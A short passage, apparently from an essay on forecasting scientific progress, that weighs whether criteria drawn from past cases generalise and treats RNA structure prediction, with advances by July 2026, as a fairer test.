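These questions sort the old cases well, but they were drawn from those cases, so the fit doesn't prove that they work on new ones. RNA is a fairer test because the questions weren't drawn from it. Judging by the third question, accurate prediction of RNA structures seemed a long way off in 2024, because there were so few measured structures to learn from. By July 2026, sooner than expected on that basis, a better method had already made up for some of the shortage.
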